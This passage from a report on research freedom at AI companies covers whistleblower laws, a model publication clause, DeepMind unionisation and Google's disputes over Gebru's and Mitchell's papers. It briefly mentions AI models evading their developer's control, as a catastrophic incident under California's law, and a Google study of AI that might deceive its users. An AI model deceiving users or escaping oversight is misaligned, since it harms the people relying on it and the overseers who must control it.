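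The fourth principle would require the most of companies, since it would protect some breaches of confidentiality. Neither OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms nor Anthropic's commitment on non-disparagement goes that far. Companies have a serious objection. An employee who wrongly believes other processes have failed could release information that helps an attacker, and nobody could take it back. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" on which the security of its systems depends.

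A company could adopt all four principles without giving its researchers the right to publish. The letter's principles protect people who warn about risks. A careful study showing that a tutor lowers exam scores might not count as such a warning, and it would still have to pass pre-publication review.

### Bargaining as a group

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recalls a petition in which more than 250 employees asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to resist an unethical military deal. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms, and proposed that Dean lead a review body. Dean did not champion the plan, and Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in April 2026.

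DeepMind workers next sought union recognition. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98 percent backed the bid. Nolan notes that this was not a vote of all DeepMind staff. In early May the workers asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics oversight body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

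On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The union welcomed the offer, but staff thought the meetings went badly. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes a union officer who called management's approach "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

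On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Steinhorn's article of 1 December anticipates a vote soon among 1,200 London employees, which the unions would win with a simple majority of those voting. Bot Mutiny puts the number at about 1,000 and describes them as being in product-focused roles, so it is unclear how many research scientists the unions would represent. Another union, Prospect, has gained access to Google's UK offices to recruit members. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law on workplace access.

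Winning the ballot might not get the staff what they want. Steinhorn reports that Google now argues employees can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 largely supports this argument, because recognition imposed by the state covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Google could therefore refuse to discuss an ethics body or a publication right.

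The union would then depend on its bargaining power. Nolan's sources, current and former Google employees, thought that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened the union's position. Steinhorn's sources stressed that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that the company fears losing them. Both could be right, since a company can cut ordinary jobs while competing for a few specialists. Informal pressure has sometimes worked at OpenAI, where president Greg Brockman scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

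None of the four demands would give researchers a right to publish. A right to refuse would let a researcher decline to work on a targeting system, but not publish a paper about the system's errors. The ethics body could release such a paper only if its charter gave it power over publication. If the union can get Google to discuss subjects beyond the legal minimum, it could also ask for a publication clause, which would protect junior researchers who could never have obtained one alone.

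### A model publication clause

Contracts for clinical trials often contain publication clauses, and an AI company could adapt the idea for its own employees. The following draft combines listed grounds for delay, a deadline, release by default and a named decision-maker:

1. The researcher sends the paper to [name], the publication officer, who does not report to anyone responsible for products or sales.
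2. Within 30 days, the officer may require changes only to protect personal data, to withhold details that would materially help an attacker, or to protect a trade secret. The officer must identify each passage in writing and request the smallest change that solves the problem. Harm to sales, reputation or the company's position in a lawsuit is not a ground.
3. The company may point out errors and publish a reply, but may not delay the paper because it disagrees with the findings.
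4. If the officer misses the deadline, the researcher may publish.
5. If the researcher disputes a change, [name], an arbitrator from outside the company, decides within 21 days. The researcher may then publish everything that the arbitrator allows.
6. The company licenses the text for publication and waives its confidentiality and non-disparagement terms for anything published under this clause.
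7. The company may not dismiss or demote the researcher, or withhold pay, because of the paper. If it dismisses the researcher within a year of publication, it must prove that it had another reason.
8. The company may not change this clause for research already under way without the researcher's written consent.

Under this clause, the tutor study would be ready to publish within 51 days, even if the arbitrator had to decide whether the description of the tutor's answers revealed a trade secret. The senior scientist could still recommend further analysis, but could not delay the paper until the schools had signed.

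Release by default is the riskiest part. An overworked officer might miss the deadline on a paper that explains how to attack a widely used system. The company could reduce this risk by sending every security paper straight to the arbitrator, but managers would then be tempted to classify awkward papers as security research.

**At-will employment.** In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any lawful reason. The seventh term creates an exception, but a company could still dismiss the researcher after thirteen months or eliminate the team and cite costs. British employees have more protection because, after a qualifying period, an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them. In either country, the company could also stop giving the researcher interesting work.

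**Remedies.** Release by default lets a researcher publish once the deadline passes, so a company that wants to stop publication has to go to court. Without that term, a researcher with a blocked paper would have to sue, and the damages for a paper that never appeared are hard to calculate. Compensation for wrongful dismissal is a weaker deterrent. Courts usually subtract from the award what the person earns, or could have earned, in a new job, so a researcher whom a competitor hires within a month might recover very little. The contract could set a fixed payment instead, but courts in both countries can refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

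UK and US law already limit gagging clauses. In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law, though Radar Digital cautions that this does not cover all public criticism. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, and federal labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions. These rules might help a researcher report evidence of wrongdoing to the authorities, but they would seldom entitle anyone to publish a paper about a lawful product that works badly. The waiver in the sixth term would therefore still be necessary.

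The clause also applies only once researchers have written a paper. A company worried about the tutor results could cancel the study or cut off access to the exam data before then. It could also ask its lawyers to commission the work, hoping that legal privilege would keep the results confidential. To close these gaps, the contract would have to guarantee access to data for studies already under way, and few companies would readily give up that much control over their products and records.

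## What AI laws protect, and what they leave out

Few companies would agree to a contract that gives researchers the right to publish. A legislature could grant that right, but none of the main AI laws does. These laws protect some employees who report certain dangers or offences, usually to an authority, but they let the company decide whether to publish a paper.

A hypothetical case shows the limits of AI laws. An economist at a large AI developer finds that businesses that bought its customer-service agent cut a quarter of their support jobs within a year, 30,000 in all. The layoffs were legal and the product works as advertised, but the company blocks publication of the study. Such a case is plausible, given the reported disputes over publication in OpenAI's economic research team.

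| Law | Whom it protects | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Private lawsuits over retaliation; fines of up to $1 million for other breaches |
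| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None for retaliation; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other breaches |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same group as California; all employees if they disclose a breach of the act | The same as California | The same as California, plus a state agency; no recipient named for the all-employee rule | Lawsuits under the state's Whistleblower Act; fines as in New York for other breaches |
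| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive, since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public under certain conditions | Compensation and penalties under national law; for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | People who develop or deploy AI | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and serious dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager | Reinstatement and double back pay |

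### California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. Covered employees may report breaches of the act and dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

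The economist is not in the protected group. Moving to a safety team wouldn't help, because 30,000 lost jobs are neither injuries nor property damage. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees too, but only if they have reason to believe that someone broke a law or regulation.

A California Legislature analysis, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, describes protection for any employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The economist would also have lost under the earlier wording, which covered only critical risks and misleading statements about how the developer managed them.

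In court, covered employees need only show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter colleagues from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the act overall but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

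The burden of proof matters because companies seldom admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive who objected to a product launch, raised child-safety concerns, and was dismissed by OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. California's rule could make it easier to test such an explanation in court, but it probably wouldn't apply here because the reported concerns were not about catastrophic risk.

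The act's $1 million fines apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misstates a catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, but not when it retaliates against an employee. A company that voluntarily wrote a publication right for safety researchers into its framework could therefore be fined for violating it, and a covered employee could report the violation. The company could still remove the right later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

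### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York passed broader protections but repealed them before they took effect. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, omits all of these protections. It also lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* rules out private lawsuits under the act.

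Researchers in New York can still use the state's general labour law, which protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It would not protect the economist, who has found neither.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's definition of a covered employee almost word for word. It bars private lawsuits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so an Illinois researcher would have to sue over retaliation under the state's older Whistleblower Act.

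SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses, in good faith, any violation of the AI act. The Whistleblower Act's main provisions specify who must receive a disclosure, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new provision names no recipient. A researcher could therefore argue that it protects publishing a paper that discloses a violation.

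A developer would probably break the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it publicly played down a risk it knew to be higher, such as the chance that its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A researcher who published a paper showing this might be safe from dismissal, but a judge could decide that lawmakers meant to protect only reports to a suitable authority. Either way, the economist's paper reveals no violation of the act.

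From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted versions of the company's published safety documents and assess its internal controls, so an audit might reveal that a risk summary left out a bad result. But auditors, who will check compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, will have no duty to look for suppressed papers on other subjects.

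Connecticut has followed California more closely than New York did. Its protections for employees who report catastrophic risks took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, but they would not help the economist either.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act extends the protections of the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. They may report to their employer or go directly to an authority. They may also go public if the authority takes no appropriate action in time, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Someone who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

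A European safety researcher could therefore report a breach of the AI Act, wait for an answer and then publish the evidence. The economist, however, has no breach to report. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines broadly enough to include serious harm to society as a whole. The economist might argue that mass job losses qualify, but the act doesn't require a developer to publish every study of such a risk, so keeping the paper private would probably be lawful.

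### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It was still there in June 2026, according to the bill tracker Legisletter (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

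The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. This would address a complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill, which Grassley presents as a response to severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage disclosures.

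Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already meets most of the requirements of strong whistleblower legislation. But they warn that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. The economist would also be unprotected, because losing a job is not normally a danger to public health or safety. Telling Congress about the layoffs would therefore be risky, even though lawmakers might badly want the figures.

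Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine whether California's employees lost their protection.

### Reporting and publishing

These laws can fully protect a researcher whose finding is never published. Suppose a safety tester in California discovers that a new model gives expert help in making a pathogen, and the company plans to release it anyway. The tester can tell the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates. The attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. But SB 53 exempts the report from the state's public records law, and the attorney general's annual report will contain only anonymised, aggregated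 information.

Secrecy makes sense in this example because the paper could help an attacker, and because an official can check an alarming claim before it spreads. These reasons are much weaker for the economist's paper, which contains nothing an attacker could use. Its natural readers are workers, colleges and legislators. A report to the attorney general would achieve little, because the company has done nothing illegal for the office to stop.

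SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before releasing a new model. The company writes the summary and may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If the summary misrepresents a tester's result, the tester can report a possible violation, although the company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

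By early December 2026, there was no known court ruling, fine or public complaint over a researcher's disclosure under any of these laws. The New York and Illinois acts had not taken effect, and the EU protections were four months old. California's law had been in force for 11 months, but the attorney general may have received confidential reports that outsiders don't know about. The attorney general's annual reports, due to begin in January 2027, should at least indicate whether employees are using the law.

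### The European Parliament's proposal

The European Parliament's resolution of 17 January 2024, *Promotion of the freedom of scientific research in the EU*, asked the European Commission to propose binding legislation. It would give researchers the right to publish and share their results, and to speak critically about their institution, "without fear of reprisal". Governments would have to protect researchers from undue interference by third parties, investigate alleged violations and hold those responsible to account.

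The recommendation could cover company researchers because it calls for a broad definition of a researcher, based on a separate EU proposal on research careers that includes people working in business. But most of the text is about universities and similar institutions, and some of its rights would be hard to apply in a company. For example, an AI developer could hardly let every employee choose their own research topics.

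The exceptions would probably decide the economist's case. The Parliament wanted the law to balance research freedom against interests such as "obtaining legitimate competitive advantages", intellectual property and information received in confidence. The company could argue that publication would help its competitors. The economist could reply that hiding evidence of harm is not a legitimate way to compete, and that the recommendation does not allow limits that violate recognised research ethics. Judges would have to interpret the exception, since the Parliament expected case law to develop the minimum standards.

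The resolution gave researchers no enforceable right, because the Parliament can request legislation but cannot formally propose it. The Commission later included freedom of research in its plans for a European Research Area Act, a broader law on research policy that it scheduled for 2026.

### What a mandate would need

A legal mandate for research independence could borrow the deadline, the limited grounds for changes and the outside arbitrator from the model contract clause. It would also have to correct the omissions that defeat the economist under existing laws:

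- **People and subjects:** The law would cover anyone who does research for an AI developer, including contractors and former staff. It would protect findings about how products affect people, whether or not the harm is illegal or catastrophic.
- **Publication:** Researchers could publish after the deadline, and courts would not enforce confidentiality terms against a paper that had passed review. The EU directive already gives similar immunity to people who expose breaches.
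- **Enforcement:** Researchers could sue, with California's burden of proof and temporary court orders. Fines would apply to suppression and retaliation, and would rise with the company's turnover.
- **Records:** Companies would register studies when they begin, as trial reporting laws require in medicine, so that a regulator could ask what happened to one that disappeared.

Under such a law, the economist would submit the paper and the company would have 30 days to request changes. The company could remove its customers' names, but it could not withhold the total number of jobs lost on the grounds that the figure might put off buyers. If the company cancelled the study halfway through, the study would still appear in the register.

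Companies would object that even a careful paper can reveal trade secrets. The economist's data might show which industries buy the product and how much they save, which would be useful to a competitor. In the United States, this objection has a constitutional basis. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. To reduce the problem, a mandate could let companies redact genuine secrets, as SB 53 does, but require them to leave enough evidence to support the finding. An arbitrator would still face difficult cases where the numbers that support the finding are themselves trade secrets.

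Security is a stronger objection, because a wrong decision could be disastrous. Lawmakers could exclude security papers from automatic release and send them to an expert government body. That body would also need the power to reject false security labels quickly. Few papers on jobs, schooling or mental health would need this review.

The First Amendment may be the hardest legal obstacle in the United States, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law that forced a developer to publish the economist's paper as its own could face the same challenge. A law that let the economist publish under their own name, with a notice that the company doesn't endorse the findings,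 would be easier to defend. The company could also publish its criticisms. The law should protect favourable and unfavourable findings equally, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that favour one viewpoint.

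## Google's promised reforms after the 2020 and 2021 departures

Until a legislature passes such a law, researchers depend on what their employer promises them. Google made several promises in early 2021, after parting with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, a group of about 12 people who studied the social effects of AI. Journalists obtained many of the company's internal emails and memos, so outsiders know much more about this dispute than about most others.

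### The "sensitive topics" review

Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review, which Dave and Dastin described for Reuters that December, using internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Three employees said the review began in June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, religion and bias in Google's own services.

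According to one of the webpages, even projects that seem inoffensive can raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Google thus acknowledged in writing that it reviews research to protect its reputation, which companies rarely admit. Reviewing a paper for that reason is not the same as suppressing it, but Dave and Dastin found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light.

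One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services like YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned that these systems can spread disinformation, produce discriminatory results and increase political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products.

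The authors of another paper softened a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source.

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. In February 2021, co-author Nicholas Carlini complained to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, Carlini wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content.

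Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and said they had corrected the authors' inaccurate use of legal terms. That could explain why they removed "breach", which has a specific legal meaning, but not why "dangers" had to be changed to "risks" or why a finding had to be removed.

### The language-model paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender from outside Google, wrote a survey of the problems with large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The survey, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that models trained on huge amounts of text absorb human prejudices and are very hard to audit. Fortune (2020) reported that the paper also discussed the environmental impact of training and cited an estimate that training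 Google's BERT model had produced about as much carbon dioxide as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. About six weeks later, a vice president, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors, and gave her until 27 November.

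*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document about the paper's alleged faults and told him to read it aloud to her rather than send it. By Gebru's account, it contained no specific edits. It criticized the paper as too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply without knowing who her critics were.

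Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was ready. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of her email to the list.

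Google and Gebru disagree about nearly every step of her departure. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email to the list and a message to staff from Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research. Dean wrote that Gebru had resigned. He also wrote that the paper had been shared only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and that they had sent her no feedback in two months. A staff protest group, Google Walkout for Real Change, used data from internal reviews to dispute the two-week rule.

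Gebru lost her job over the dispute, but whether she resigned or was dismissed depends on how one reads her offer. She had said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google chose an earlier date.

Dean's criticism of the paper deserves to be taken seriously. He later told staff that it cited environmental data that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred", although Gebru defended the citation. Google researchers argued in an April 2021 paper that one widely cited estimate of a model's emissions was 88 times too high. An error that large would need correcting, but removing Google employees' names from the paper would not have corrected it. Google could fairly refuse to be associated with work it thought inaccurate. If accuracy had been its main concern, though, it could have sent the authors a list of the missing studies and asked them to revise.

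The paper came out in early 2021 without Google's name on it. Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" because Google had ordered her to remove her name.

### The team's demands and Mitchell's dismissal

Two weeks after Gebru's exit, her former team demanded that management remove Kacholia from the team's reporting chain, explain the dismissal, open up the review of staff papers and commit to greater academic freedom, according to *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020). More than 2,600 employees had already signed a petition for academic freedom. Nine members of Congress also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask about the company's publication policies.

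Mitchell told Reuters that blocking papers on grounds that good peer review would not support was a serious censorship problem. She used a script to search her corporate email for notes on alleged discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

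Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, had feared retaliation as soon as Google locked her out. A company can legitimately forbid staff to take colleagues' private data, but outsiders have not seen the files and cannot tell whether dismissal was proportionate. Her case is weaker evidence about research independence than Gebru's because Google's stated reason did not involve a paper.

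### What Google promised

On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google told employees that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit, but it did not disclose the findings. In a memo obtained by Axios (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021), Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity and announced several changes. Research executives gave more details at a staff meeting that day, and Reuters later heard a recording. In May, Google also promised to double its AI ethics research staff to 200, as Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported.

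| Promise | Due date | What is documented | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-resources review of "sensitive" exits | None given | The announcement, on the day of Mitchell's dismissal | Nothing, unless a departing employee described the process |
| New responsible AI centre under Marian Croak | Immediate | Croak took over ten teams, including Ethical AI | The appointment and reporting line |
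| Simpler paper review, with a risk questionnaire | End of June 2021 | Teams were testing the questionnaire in February; no known public confirmation of the full launch | Only what researchers or leaks revealed |
| Diversity goals in senior executives' evaluations, and more than double the staff working on employee retention | None given | The announcement | Very little |
| Racial equity assessment of the AI organisation by a consulting firm | None given | An executive said Google was bringing in a firm | Nothing, unless Google published the results |
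| 200 AI ethics researchers and a bigger budget | "In the coming years" | The announcement; Google declined to give funding details | Very little without regular staff and budget figures |

Google most clearly kept its promise to set up Croak's centre. Fortune reported that Kacholia no longer oversaw the ethics researchers, a change their team had demanded. But Croak reported to Dean, who had defended the decision to block the paper, so the new structure did not give the team an independent route to publication. VentureBeat reported that several team members learned of the reorganisation from the press.

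Only one promise was about papers, and it was the most specific. Executives told staff that a questionnaire would assess each project's risks and help scientists through the review, and that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research, according to The Hill's *Google vows to change oversight of internal research*.

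In his memo, which NDTV quotes from a Bloomberg report, Dean also promised to make clear "who is accountable at each step". This partly met what Gebru had asked for before she lost her job, as she pointed out on Twitter. But the memo did not address whether the ethics team could criticise technology that Google sells. None of the reported changes limited the grounds on which reviewers could block a paper, or let a researcher appeal to someone outside the company, so Google could have introduced the new process on time and still used it to reject the language-model paper.

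### Departures and protests

Two employees had resigned over Gebru's exit before the February memo, according to KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. Bengio resigned in April 2021. Fortune (2021) notes that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the disagreements behind their departures, so his reasons are uncertain. Alex Hanna, a member of the Ethical AI team who had publicly accused research managers of having "zero accountability", left in February 2022 for a research institute that Gebru had founded. The following month Google dismissed another researcher after a separate dispute over a paper on chip design.

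Academics also protested. In December 2020, some researchers began refusing to review Google's AI papers, according to VentureBeat (2020). FAccT, the conference that had accepted the language-model paper, suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. Luke Stark, a professor at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

These protests embarrassed Google but put little financial pressure on it. A conference or professor that refuses the company's money gives up needed funding, while Google saves a small sum. Refusing to review Google's papers could have hurt it more, since its researchers need publications for their careers, but editors can usually find other reviewers.

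In March 2021, a group of Google employees published a letter supporting Gebru and Mitchell and urged Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers, VentureBeat reported. The whistleblower laws passed since then would probably not have covered the language-model paper, because it mostly described harms that were lawful and far from catastrophic.

### The publication rules at Google DeepMind

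In 2023 Google merged Brain, which had housed the Ethical AI team, with DeepMind. Carlini, whose paper the lawyers had edited, left for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over the years. Carlini blamed DeepMind's leaders rather than immediate managers, and thought that scientific papers should not contain publicity or be hedged like legal briefs.

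Carlini also wrote that outsiders might think he had been "publishing just fine", but that he had done so only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. A less established researcher might not dare to do that. Carlini acknowledged that being able to leave a good job over the issue was a privilege. He left out the details of his internal complaints, so readers cannot tell which papers Google delayed or why.

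A month later the Financial Times reported the tighter vetting, six-month delays and refusals at DeepMind, and its sources said commercial competition was a major reason. ITdaily adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' AI systems to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News reports in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that these included work on flaws in OpenAI's models. Delaying such a paper can be responsible because it gives the other company time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it, but blocking it permanently to avoid a quarrel leaves that company's users exposed.

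One former DeepMind scientist said the company had come to care more about products and less about research for the public good. Some researchers left because of the restrictions, and one called being unable to publish a "career killer". This fits the theory that companies lose staff when they are secretive, though DeepMind's losses were apparently not large enough to make it reverse the policy.

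DeepMind admitted that its policy had changed but said it still shared a great deal of research. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the Financial Times report, also includes DeepMind's defence that the new rules were meant to tell researchers early on what they could publish, and that it was still publishing hundreds of papers a year. Early guidance can save a researcher from spending a year on a paper that the company will never release, but it may also stop some research from beginning.

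Google's structure changed again in August 2026, when Dean left the company and Demis Hassabis went from being DeepMind's chief executive to its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. Google said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, but engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. That month Google also moved a 90-person responsibility team from DeepMind to the division that handles lobbying, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. In November, staff protested against their contracts' lifetime ban on criticism.

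There is no known public account of how DeepMind reviews papers at the end of 2026. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company decides before launch whether AI models and products are safe enough to release, but those reviews don't cover whether a researcher may publish a paper about a product's faults.

### Google's defence

Google's best argument is that its researchers keep publishing work on the dangers of AI. Dean said in 2020 that they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. The 2026 report lists more recent work, including a study of how highly capable AI might deceive its users and a framework for measuring how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. Google Walkout therefore went too far in claiming, as quoted in The New Republic, that the company tolerates only research that supports its profits.

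But most of the examples Google lists involve dangers that every developer faces. A paper about how future AI might deceive people does Google little harm, and may even make it look responsible. Research showing that Gemini performs worse than a competitor's model could lose it customers, and researchers at DeepMind say it held back papers of this kind. The recommendation paper fits this pattern too. Its authors could discuss the challenges of such systems but removed the references to Google's products.

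Review can also improve papers. Google's lawyers may have corrected legal errors in Carlini's paper, and a reviewer who knew about more efficient hardware could have strengthened the language-model paper. Google would have a stronger case if it released records showing that its reviewers demand the same precision from papers favourable to the company.

### How the safeguards did on the four questions

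Gebru invoked Google's safeguard against a commercial interest as far as she could. Her paper had been approved in Google's ordinary review, and when a vice president overruled the approval, she asked for the reasons. Google had no appeal process that obliged anyone to answer. No researcher is known to have used the revised process promised for June 2021 in a similar dispute, so it has not been shown to protect research against a commercial interest, even if it worked well for ordinary papers.

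The language-model paper was published with its criticisms of the technology intact, but only after Google had withdrawn its name. The paper on training data kept its main finding, that models can leak personal information, but lost its discussion of the legal risks. The recommendation paper changed the most, because a warning about harms became a statement about benefits.

Gebru did not keep her job, but Carlini stayed at Google for four years after attacking the lawyers' edits in front of hundreds of colleagues, which counts in Google's favour. Unlike Gebru, Carlini had not threatened to resign and had complained after the paper was already public. It is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

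Google promised to simplify its review in 2021, but by 2025 researchers were describing a stricter one. The public record doesn't show whether the company kept the promise for a time and then tightened the rules after the merger, or never fully delivered the new process.

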